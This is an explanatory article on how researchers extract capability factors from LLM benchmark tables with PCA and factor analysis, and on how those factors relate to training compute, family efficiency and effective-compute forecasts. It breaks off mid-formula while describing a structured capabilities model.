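# Capability factors in benchmark scores and the compute efficiency of model families

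## Training compute, benchmark scores and the claim of a single capability axis

Capability factors are weighted combinations of benchmark scores that capture what many benchmarks have in common. Researchers extract them from published results for large language models and compare them with the amount of computation used to train each model. They have repeatedly found that a few factors account for most of the differences between models, and that some developers get more capability than others from the same amount of computation. Both findings bear on the assumption, behind many forecasts of AI progress, that a model's abilities can be predicted from a single axis of training computation, adjusted for how efficiently its developer used it.

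### Scores, families and compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, HellaSwag tests common sense, and HumanEval asks for short computer programs. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers, but the usable range is narrower than 0 to 100%. Blind guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%. Errors in the test can also keep even a very strong model below 100% (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*).

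A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. Meta's Llama-2 family has three models, 7B, 13B and 70B, named for how many billions of parameters (the values adjusted during training) they have. Meta trained all three on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so they differ mainly in size.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run takes. Hardly anyone counts them directly. The usual estimate is

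$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and another four to work out how the parameters should change. For Llama-2 7B this gives $6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The 70B model, with ten times the parameters and the same data, comes to $8.4 \times 10^{23}$.

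The accuracy of a training compute estimate depends on the published parameter and token counts, and OpenAI has released neither for GPT-4. Researchers must also decide what counts as training. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) included the extra tokens for models such as CodeLlama, which Meta trained further on program code. They left out the data used to turn a raw model into a chat assistant, reasoning that it is usually a small fraction of the total.

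### The scaling law within one family

Within a family, error falls with compute in a regular way. For a model $m$ in family $f$ with error $E_m$, the ordinary scaling law is a straight line in logarithms:

$$\log E_m \approx \beta_f \log C_m + \alpha_f.$$

The slope $\beta_f$ is negative, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by the same proportion. Both coefficients have the subscript $f$ because each family has its own pair, and each new benchmark requires a new pair.

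The law works well for quantities such as a model's average error in predicting the next token, which has no upper limit, but less well for test scores. In the MMLU results that Ruan and colleagues list, Llama-2 7B answers 43.8% of the questions correctly and Llama-2 70B answers 69.8%. The errors are 56.2% and 30.2%, so ten times the compute multiplied the error by about 0.54. At the same rate, a model with a tenth of the 7B model's compute would have an error of 105%, which is impossible.

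The standard repair is to replace the logarithm of the error with its log-odds, $\sigma^{-1}(E) = \log\frac{E}{1-E}$:

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta_f \log C_m + \alpha_f.$$

This is the logistic form, in which the score plotted against log compute follows an S-curve that flattens at both ends. Fitted to the same two Llama-2 models, it predicts an error of 79% for the small model and a score of about 87% for a model with ten times the compute of the 70B. The first prediction is still slightly off, since 21% correct is worse than guessing. Strictly, a fit to a multiple-choice test also needs a floor at the guessing rate.

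Any two points lie on a line, so the example illustrates the formula but doesn't test it. Real fits have only slightly more data, since Ruan and colleagues put the usual number of models at three to five per family. Because two points are enough to determine a line, a family of three models leaves only one spare observation for checking the fit.

Ho and colleagues condense many benchmarks into one capability score per model and fit it, within a family, as a slope times log compute plus a constant. They had enough data for three families, each a generation of Meta's Llama models with four models, and found slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. These differences matter when the slope is used to estimate how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent in that calculation. The estimated yearly reductions are 5×, 4× and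 20×, respectively. Ho and colleagues could not explain the third family's low slope and trusted it less, but had no strong reason to drop it.

Sparse data can also make a steep climb in a score look like a sudden jump. If the climb happens over a narrow range of compute, and only five models cover many orders of magnitude, the climb falls between two models.

### Why researchers pool families, and what it costs

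Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) plotted 36 model sizes from 11 architectures together, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, followed a fairly smooth S-curve. Predictions for held-out larger models, based on the smaller ones, were off by an average of 6 percentage points for a tenfold extrapolation in compute. Scores on individual tasks were much harder to predict, though still more predictable than chance. Some tasks that had looked unpredictable with a handful of models looked reasonably orderly with dozens.

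But pooling assumes that compute means the same thing in every family. Epoch AI placed each model on the horizontal axis according to its parameters and tokens alone, so two models with equal numbers landed on the same spot whoever trained them. Ruan and colleagues' data show how far apart such models can be:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
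| OPT-66B | 66 billion | 0.18 trillion | 7.1 × 10²² | 27% | 76% |
| Llama-13B | 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 48% | 81% |
| Llama-2 7B | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 44% | 78% |
| Yi-6B | 6 billion | 3.0 trillion | 10.8 × 10²² | 64% | 77% |

The largest compute figure in the table is about one and a half times the smallest, but the MMLU scores range from little better than guessing to nearly two thirds correct. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes an earlier benchmark scaling law for ignoring systematic differences between model families, which it argues may make predictions less accurate.

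### The one-axis claim

One can keep the single curve and still allow for these differences by giving each family an efficiency term:

$$\text{capability}_m = F(A_f \times C_m).$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's training compute, $A_f$ measures how efficiently its family uses compute, and $F$ is the same function for every model. The product $A_f \times C_m$ is the model's effective compute. "Capability" means the model's full set of benchmark scores, so the claim is that effective compute alone determines all of them.

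Since $\log(A \times C) = \log A + \log C$, a more efficient family has the same curve as a less efficient one, shifted left on the log-compute axis. If one family's $A$ is four times another's, its models should match, on every benchmark, the other family's models that used four times as much compute.

If every score depends only on effective compute and rises with it, any two models must rank in the same order on every test. In the table, Llama-13B beats Yi-6B by 4 points on HellaSwag but loses to it by 16 on MMLU, and no choice of efficiency terms can produce both results. One such pair doesn't refute the claim as an approximation, and few people who use the claim take it to be exact. Ho and colleagues, whose method gives each model one number, acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do. The dispute is over how large and how systematic the exceptions are.

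The formula separately assumes that $A$ is constant within a family. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares training methods using a function $f(C)$, where the newer method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the older one with compute $C$. If $f$ is constant, a single multiplier describes the improvement. If $f$ grows with $C$, the newer method reduces the compute needed by a larger factor in large runs than in small ones, so a multiplier means little without a stated scale.

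### Who relies on effective compute

Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) contains an early version of the idea. They retrained a series of image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system. By 2018 the number had fallen 25-fold. Over the same years, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold. They multiplied the two figures to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, meaning how much the 2012 methods would have had to be scaled up to match the abilities of 2018 systems. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

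Their other measurements suggest one reason for caution, which is that efficiency in this sense is specific to a task and a level of performance. The gain in image classification was 44-fold over the seven years to 2019, while the gain in machine translation was 61-fold in three years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the same point about regulation, arguing that nobody can state a model's effective compute without first choosing a measure of performance, such as its error in predicting text. The claim of a single capability axis amounts to saying that this choice makes no difference.

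Forecasters use effective compute because it combines several trends into one. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He writes the effective compute of the largest training run as the product of software quality, operations per dollar and dollars spent, so their growth rates add up. His best guess is that the transition requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, the transition would take eight years. His full simulation, which also lets AI speed up its own development and samples over the uncertain inputs, gives a median of about three years.

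METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, has almost exactly the one-axis formula at its centre. The share of AI research tasks that AI can automate is

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log(C \times S) - \log E_{\text{half}})\big),$$

where $S$ is the efficiency multiplier from better software, $E_{\text{half}}$ is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly automation follows. Kwa lists two key uncertainties for timelines, and both concern this line: how to measure progress in algorithms, and how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks.

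These economic models rely on a weaker assumption than the full claim of a single capability axis. They need a stable relation between effective compute and the share of tasks automated, which could hold roughly even if two developers' models were good at different things. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) treats effective compute as a "sufficient statistic" for AI capabilities, meaning that nothing else about a system adds information. Its discussion of limitations qualifies this assumption, because some advances reduce the compute needed for existing abilities while others make new abilities possible, and a single multiplier does not distinguish between them. Automation thresholds could therefore be reached earlier or later than *GATE* predicts.

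### Three questions in one

Evidence about benchmark scores often enters this debate as if it answered one question. There are at least three, and they can come apart.

One can count the factors in a table of benchmark scores without knowing any model's compute. Ruan and colleagues find that three factors account for about 97% of the variation. Finding more than one factor does not refute the one-axis claim, nor would finding only one prove it. Suppose scores on an easy test level off early, while scores on a hard test start to rise late. Models that differ only in effective compute would then trace a curved path through the space of scores, and a method that looks for straight lines would report two factors.

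A table of benchmark scores could have one dominant factor that depends more on good data than on training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists post-training, data selection and the date of the model as influences that weaken the link between pretraining compute and the finished model's performance. An efficiency term $A$ can account for these influences after the fact, but if every new model needs its own value of $A$, the formula can't predict how a new model will perform.

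The one-axis claim requires a single efficiency multiplier to account for a family's results on every factor. The claim could fail even if compute drives every factor in every family, because a family might be efficient at producing one ability and inefficient at producing another. Ruan and colleagues' equations allow for this, since each family has a separate line for each factor.

### Observational scaling

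Training new models to settle these questions would be very expensive, so Ruan and colleagues used existing ones, in a method they call observational scaling. They gathered benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, largely from public leaderboards, extracted a few capability factors from the scores, and used those factors in place of compute to predict performance on other tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the method is called observational because it estimates capabilities from observed scores. It can therefore include models whose compute is secret, such as GPT-4. The drawback, as usual with observational data, is that nobody varied one ingredient at a time, and families that differ in compute often also differ in data, architecture and release date.

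## Extracting a few factors from a table of benchmark scores

Observational scaling begins with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. With eight benchmarks, each model is a point in an eight-dimensional space. If the points lie near a line or a plane, one or two numbers per model are enough to reconstruct most of its scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to find such a line or plane.

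### Principal component analysis step by step

The first step is to centre the columns by subtracting each benchmark's average from every score in its column. Each entry then shows how far a model scored above or below the average on that benchmark.

Next, find the direction of greatest variance. Choose one weight per benchmark, $w_1, \dots, w_J$, and give each model $m$ the weighted sum of its centred scores,

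$$t_m = w_1 x_{m1} + w_2 x_{m2} + \dots + w_J x_{mJ}.$$

The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variance of $t_m$ across models. The weights that maximize this variance under that condition are the loadings of the first principal component, and the resulting $t_m$ is the model's score on it.

The second component comes from repeating the search among only the weights at right angles to the first set, meaning that if you multiply each benchmark's old and new weights together, the products add up to zero. The third component must be at right angles to both of the others, and so on. $J$ benchmarks give $J$ components, whose variances add up to the total variance in the table. Software finds all the components in one calculation, in which the loadings are the eigenvectors of the matrix of covariances between benchmarks and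 the components' variances are its eigenvalues.

As a small example, take the MMLU and HellaSwag scores of the four models compared earlier, OPT-66B, Llama-13B, Llama-2 7B and Yi-6B, which average 45.6% and 77.9%. Subtracting these averages puts OPT-66B at −18.6 on MMLU and −1.6 on HellaSwag, and Yi-6B at +18.5 and −1.3. Because MMLU varies so much more, the first component is almost entirely MMLU, with a weight of 0.02 on HellaSwag, and it accounts for 98% of the variance. That large share does not indicate a strong common factor, because the two tests have a correlation of only 0.13 across these four models.

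Standardising fixes this by dividing each centred column by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has a variance of 1. The first component's share of the variance then drops from 98% to 56%, not far above the 50% that two unrelated tests would give.

For standardised scores there is a simple case in which the share follows from one number. Suppose that all pairs of $J$ benchmarks have the same positive correlation $r$. No benchmark is special, so the best weights are equal, at $1/\sqrt{J}$ each. The variance of the weighted sum is then $1 + (J-1)r$: the benchmarks' own variances contribute 1, and the correlations between them contribute the rest. The total variance is $J$, so the first component's share is

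$$\frac{1 + (J-1)\,r}{J}.$$

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, the first principal component explains $1.8/2$, or 90%, of the variance. With eight benchmarks, each pair correlated at 0.8, it explains 82.5%, and this share falls towards 80% as more are added. The later components split the remaining variance evenly, and each explains $(1-r)/J$ of the total, where $r$ is the correlation between each pair and $J$ is the number of benchmarks.

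In this case, a first component with 80% of the variance means that the tests correlate at a little under 0.8. If the correlations in a standardised table are uneven and $r$ is their average, the formula gives a minimum for the first component's share, because equal weights produce that share and the best weights do at least as well.

### The 77-model table

Ruan and colleagues applied PCA to the scores of 77 base models, meaning models without the further training that makes a chat assistant. The models include general families such as Llama and Qwen, two families of code models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, and Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on synthetic text. The eight benchmarks are MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval, plus ARC-C and Winogrande for common sense, GSM8K for mathematical word problems, TruthfulQA for truthfulness and XWinograd for multilingual ability. Where the public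 leaderboards had no score, the team ran standard evaluation software.

The first component explains nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explain about 97%. If eight equally correlated tests had a first component that explained 80%, each of the other seven components would explain just under 3%, and the first three together would explain 86%. In the real table, the second and third components together explain about 17%, and the last five explain only 3%. So there is structure beyond the first component, although some of the unevenness could come from differences in spread between benchmarks, since the scores were not standardised.

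Ruan and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability, because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. They call the second "reasoning", since it emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third "programming". The components are at right angles to each other, so for any two of them, the products of their corresponding weights sum to zero. If the first component gives every benchmark a positive weight, each later component must therefore have at least one negative weight. A model with a high "reasoning" score is good at mathematics and coding relative to its results on other tests, but may not be a good reasoner overall.

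Because negative weights are hard to interpret, the team also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows only weights of zero or more. The resulting components were easier to name and also rose smoothly with compute within model families. But two of the components overlapped, and the set had no natural order of importance, unlike principal components.

Several choices in the preparation of the table affect these results.

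For this analysis, the team used only base models, leaving out chat models to avoid the complications of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In a separate analysis of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, they found a similar pattern, and the first three components explained 98.6% of the variance.

They centred the columns but did not standardise them, reasoning that most of the scores already lie between 0 and 1. But MMLU scores in their data run from 24% to 79%, while TruthfulQA scores run only from 32% to 60%. A benchmark with half the spread has a quarter of the variance, so TruthfulQA has much less influence on the components than MMLU. It also fits poorly with the other tests, since in some families its scores fall as models grow. Standardising would give it the same variance as the other benchmarks and would probably reduce the first component's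 share. Leaving the scores unscaled is still reasonable, because a percentage point then counts the same on every test and random error on a benchmark with a narrow range is not magnified.

Under 1% of the scores were missing, or at most six in the 77-by-8 table. The team filled each gap with its column average, ran PCA, replaced the filled-in values with the first component's predictions, and repeated the last two steps until the values settled. Scores filled in this way always fit the first component. Six cells will hardly change the overall percentages, but the gaps are not scattered at random. All four Falcon models lack a HumanEval score, so their programming ability in this table is predicted from their general ability.

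The team kept three components because they covered 97% of the variation in the scores and worked well for prediction. When the team compared one to four components as predictors of results on other tasks, three gave the most reliable predictions overall, though two were sometimes as good for tasks in which models act as agents. This comparison shows how many components are useful for prediction, which may differ from the number of distinct abilities the models have.

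### Factor analysis and rotation

PCA divides up all the variance in the table, including whatever is peculiar to one test. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for studying human abilities, sets that part aside. It models a standardised score as

$$x_{mj} = \lambda_{j1} f_{m1} + \dots + \lambda_{jK} f_{mK} + \varepsilon_{mj},$$

where $f_{mk}$ is model $m$'s level on factor $k$, $\lambda_{jk}$ is the loading of benchmark $j$ on that factor, and $\varepsilon_{mj}$ covers everything specific to the benchmark, random error included. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation matrix is

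$$R = \Lambda\Lambda^\top + \Psi,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the table of loadings and $\Psi$ has the benchmark-specific variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The factors only have to explain the correlations between different benchmarks. In one common version, principal axis factoring, the analyst replaces the 1s on the diagonal of $R$ with estimates of each benchmark's shared variance, extracts factors, updates the estimates and repeats.

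If every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$, a single factor with loadings of $\sqrt{r}$ explains all the correlations, and its share of the variance is $r$. The first PCA component's share is larger by $(1-r)/J$, where $J$ is the number of tests. When $r$ is 0.8, the factor's share is 80%, while the component's is 90% for two tests and 82.5% for eight.

The choice between PCA and factor analysis matters more when a test measures something no other test does. HumanEval is the only programming benchmark in the 77-model table. PCA can build a component largely from a single column like this if its scores vary enough, whereas factor analysis would tend to assign the same variation to $\varepsilon$. The "programming" component might therefore disappear under factor analysis, even though programming is obviously a real ability. Showing that it is a shared factor would require several programming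 tests.

Rotation affects the results even more. Multiplying $\Lambda$ by a rotation leaves $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$ unchanged, so every rotation of the factors fits the data equally well. Analysts usually choose one that gives each test large loadings on only a few factors, which makes the factors easier to name. Some rotations also let the factors correlate. The variance that PCA concentrates in its first component then spreads over several factors of similar size.

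Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests. Using a rotation that allows correlated factors, they found three, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These account for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or 82% in total (the individual figures are rounded). A largest factor of 33% suggests a much weaker common ability than a first component of nearly 80% does.

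But the comparison is misleading, because the same table can have a dominant first component under PCA and three smaller factors after rotation. The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, the first component of the standardised scores explains at least about 57% of the variance. The three factors also correlate with each other (comprehension correlates with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43), so they share a good part of what they measure.

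Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran principal component analysis and principal axis factoring on the same table of 60 models and 44 tasks. Apart from the strongest component, the components resembled the factors only to a limited extent. Rankings of the models on matched components and factors correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73.

They argue for factor analysis partly because some principal components depended on a single task, and partly from a comparison with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. For the 13 models with an Arena rating, the average of the factor scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with 0.28 for the average of the principal component scores. A plain average of all the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86, so the Arena comparison is weak support for using the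 factors to rank models, and the argument that the factors are easier to interpret is stronger.

### One factor, three or eight

Other studies have found quite different numbers of factors. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a single factor in scores for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, taken from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

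*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) that used the Open LLM Leaderboard. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates and other redundant entries until 591 remained. They ran a confirmatory analysis, in which the researcher decides beforehand which tests should load on which factors. They assigned the tasks to abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The version that did fit has a general factor behind every test and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The 65.6% below is the general factor's share in this two-factor model, although the study is sometimes cited as finding only one factor.

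| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | PCA, unscaled | Share of variance and success in prediction | 3 components, 97% (first: nearly 80%) |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, rotated | Hull method | 3 factors, 82% (largest: 33%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Open LLM Leaderboard tasks | Confirmatory factor analysis | Theory first, then fit | General factor, 65.6%, plus one other |
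| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Principal axis factoring | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | 8 factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | Parallel analysis | 1 factor, 75% |

These results differ less in the size of the common element than in the number of factors reported. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, so the first component of their standardised scores would account for more than 73% of the variance, regardless of the number of tests. In Haznitrama and colleagues' table, it would account for at least 75%. The number of further factors depends on the tests, the models and the rule for when to stop extracting them.

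#### The choice of tests

A factor can appear only if the table has tests that share it. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor comes mainly from three tasks that measure next-token prediction in different kinds of text, and from a grammar test. The 77-model table has no next-token tasks, so it had little chance of producing this factor. Maimon and colleagues found a factor for understanding long documents in a collection with many reading and summarising tasks. Adding more tests of one kind makes a factor of that kind more likely. As Burnell and colleagues point out, their three factors may reflect the limits of the HELM tasks more than those of the models.

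Some factors are also much weaker than others. In the eight-factor solution, the largest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38. A squared loading is the share of a task's variance that the factor explains, so this factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any task. Counting it alongside a factor with loadings of 0.8 and above makes the models' abilities look more varied than they are.

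#### The choice of models

Correlations between tests depend on how different the models are. MMLU and HellaSwag correlate at 0.98 across the seven Qwen1.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but at 0.13 across the four models of similar compute in the earlier example. A sample with a wide range of sizes will therefore tend to have one large factor, while in a narrow sample other factors can account for more of the variation in scores. The open models in Maimon and colleagues' sample have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, a much narrower range than in the 77-model table, which may partly explain why they found more factors.

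A few unusual models can create a factor too. On Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT score 3.58 and 3.11. The next highest score is 1.04, and most are between −0.6 and 0.6. Scores on the reasoning tasks correlate largely because the same two models did very well on all of them. The overall fit across the 29 models was also poor. The CFI, a common index of fit, was 0.70, where psychologists normally expect at least 0.90. A second, Bayesian analysis found nearly the same three factors, but it used the same 29 models, so it can't show whether another sample would produce them.

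Language models are not a random sample from a stable population. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the set of available models changes quickly. Models in the same family are also closely related, so 77 models provide less independent evidence than 77 people would.

#### The rule for when to stop

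Kaiser's rule keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above 1. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so a factor must account for more variance than a single benchmark to be kept. But unrelated tests show some correlation by chance, and PCA readily extracts factors from it. For a table of pure noise with 60 models and 44 tasks, random-matrix theory predicts a largest eigenvalue of a little over 3, with about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues above 1. Real benchmark scores share so much variance that less is left for noise, and Maimon and colleagues' eight factors are far fewer than 18, but the rule does not correct for chance factors.

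Parallel analysis adds that protection:

1. Generate many random tables with the same numbers of rows and columns as the real one, but no relation between the columns.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of each random table, and from these the average largest eigenvalue, the average second-largest, and so on. Stricter versions use a high percentile, often the 95th, instead of the average.
3. Compare the real eigenvalues with the random ones in order, and stop at the first that fails to exceed its random counterpart.

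This rule gave Haznitrama and colleagues one factor, but it could easily miss a modest second ability when the first factor is very strong. With 10 benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 10. The first factor accounted for 75% of the variance, which left at most 2.5 for the other nine. In random tables of this size the second eigenvalue is about 1.3, so a second factor would have needed about half of that remainder to pass.

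Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which compares solutions with different numbers of factors and selects the one beyond which extra factors improve the fit only slightly.

Another way to check the number of factors is to remove some of the data and repeat the analysis. Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models five times and recovered all eight factors, with their directions shifted by less than 14 degrees. Leaving out one task at a time shifted them by at most 2.4 degrees. When they extracted six or seven factors instead of eight, some merged or disappeared. This is decent evidence that the pattern comes from the table as a whole rather than a handful of rows. These checks can't show that a different set of tasks would give the same eight factors.

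### The same loadings in every family

All these analyses pool model families, which requires an assumption about how factors turn into scores. For Ruan and colleagues, the relation is

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^\top S_m,$$

where $B_{i,m}$ is model $m$'s result on benchmark $i$, $S_m$ lists its levels on the factors, and $\gamma_i$ holds the benchmark's loadings. There is no subscript $f$ for family on $\gamma_i$. Families may have different levels of each factor, but two models with the same levels should get roughly the same scores on every benchmark, whoever trained them.

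Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in the same way across groups. A mathematics test full of long word problems may measure mathematics in native speakers but partly measure reading in everyone else, so equal scores mean different things in the two groups. The usual check is to fit the factor model separately in each group, then see whether the fit gets much worse when the loadings and baseline scores must be equal across groups.

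Families of language models are too small to analyse separately for factors. The 77-model table has fewer than four models per family on average, and after centring, a family of four can yield at most three components, however many factors underlie its scores. The similar results for base and instruction-tuned models are reassuring, but they are not a comparison between families.

Some of the published scores are hard to explain with a single factor. Pythia-1B and Qwen1.5-0.5B have similar scores, about 50% on HellaSwag and 38 or 39% on TruthfulQA. As HellaSwag scores rise to 70% in the Pythia family, TruthfulQA scores fall to 33%, but in the Qwen1.5 family TruthfulQA scores rise to 47% as HellaSwag scores reach 72%. With a single factor, TruthfulQA would need a negative loading for Pythia and a positive one for Qwen1.5.

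With a second factor, the families can still share common loadings, because the Qwen models also improve greatly on MMLU over this range while the Pythia models stay near chance. The Phi family is harder to fit. Phi-2 scores 73% on Winogrande and 53% on the multilingual XWinograd, whereas Llama-2 7B scores 74% and 75%, and none of the three named components relates to languages. One could add a fourth factor or give Phi its own loadings, but the table has only two Phi models, too few to decide between these options.

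Contamination would break the assumption in a different way. If a family's training data included GSM8K questions, its models would do better on that test than their mathematical ability warrants. With shared loadings, the extra points would raise the models' scores on the "reasoning" component, and a comparison with training compute would then make the family look more efficient at reasoning than it is.

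## Why one factor dominates the scores

When the first component explains 80% of the variance, models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Several things could cause this. All the tests might draw on one underlying ability. Larger models might do better at everything, and so might newer ones. Models might learn many skills from the same training text. Or developers might work on many unrelated skills at once because customers want all of them.

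These explanations overlap, since newer models are often larger too, but they have different implications for the one-axis claim. A single underlying ability should carry over to tests that nobody has written yet. Skills that developers improve separately will rise together only as long as developers keep working on all of them.

### How the choice of models changes the factor

A wide range of model sizes tends to enlarge the first component. To see by how much, suppose that model $m$'s score on benchmark $j$ is

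$$x_{mj} = s_m + e_{mj},$$

where $s_m$ is the effect of the model's scale, which is the same on every benchmark, and $e_{mj}$ is its skill at that particular test. The skills are unrelated to each other and to scale. Let the scale effect have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across models, and each skill a standard deviation of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at $r = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. With that value of $r$, the earlier formula for $J$ equally correlated benchmarks gives the first component a share of

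$$\frac{J\sigma^2 + 1}{J(\sigma^2 + 1)}.$$

With eight benchmarks and equal spreads ($\sigma = 1$), the share is $9/16$, or 56%. If the scale effect spreads twice as widely ($\sigma = 2$), the share rises to $33/40$, or about 83%. When the scale effect is proportional to log compute, its spread doubles if the models are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute instead of two. The eight skills are just as independent in both cases. A researcher could get the larger figure just by adding some very small and very large models to the table.

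In this invented example, scale raises every score, so a single axis is a good guide when comparing a small model with a much larger one. The first component explains 83% of the variance across all the models, but it is useless for comparing models of equal scale, because among them a high score on one test doesn't help predict scores on the other seven.

Results from real scores also depend on the sample. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two dimensions capture the dominant variation in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but describes this as a property of the current data that future releases could change.

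### The comparison with human intelligence

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac compared the average correlation of 0.73 between their tests with the 0.45 to 0.50 found in people. Their general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people.

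Part of the gap comes from measurement noise. People get tired and distracted, which makes their scores noisier than models' scores and weakens the correlations. Reliability measures how free of noise a test is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilić and Gignac report a median reliability of 0.97 for their model tests and estimate perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice for the subtests of a standard human intelligence test. The usual correction, when tests are equally reliable, is to divide the average correlation by the reliability. This gives about 0.75 for models and 0.61 for people, which removes a little under half of the gap.

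The tests for models were also more alike than the tests for people. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, which broad human batteries include, and Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the factor. But they point out that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, a widely used human battery, correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60. Haznitrama and colleagues think the single factor they found is mainly a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, so they built a different set of cognitive tests.

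The scale-spread calculation suggests that one factor also dominates because the models vary so much in size. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample range from about 100 million to more than 200 billion parameters, and no human sample has anything like that range in brain size.

Even in people, a strong general factor doesn't show that there is a single general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical pattern, psychometric *g*, from the idea that one mental capacity causes it, psychological *g*. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed how the pattern could arise without such a capacity. Suppose people differ on 100 small, independent mental elements, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 elements, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, close to the human average, even though no element has to be involved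 in every test. According to a later theory, mutualism, separate abilities become correlated because they help each other grow during development.

### Allowing for model size

If the general factor only reflects scale, it should shrink once the analysis controls for scale. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so a linear fit on parameter count explains only about 29% of the variance in the factor. The rank correlation was 0.62. Scores on the factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

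Ryan Kearns made a more direct attempt in his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used 4,395 open models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with sizes from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. For each model he collected scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm.

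He first fitted an S-curve to each subtask, predicting the score from the logarithm of the parameter count, with a floor at the guessing rate. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in each subtask. He then subtracted the predictions from the scores, leaving how far each model scored above or below what its size predicted. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. So size explains part of the common factor, but models that do better than their size predicts on one subtask still tend to do so on the others.

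Some of the remaining correlation may also come from scale, because Kearns measured scale by parameter count rather than training compute, and the two can rank models very differently. OPT-66B has eleven times as many parameters as Yi-6B, but Yi-6B used about 50% more compute because it trained on much more text.

#### The structured capabilities model

Kearns then built size into the factor model, in what he calls the structured capabilities model. Model $m$'s level on factor $k$ depends on its parameter count $N_m$:

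$$f_{mk} = w_k \log N_m + u_{mk},$$

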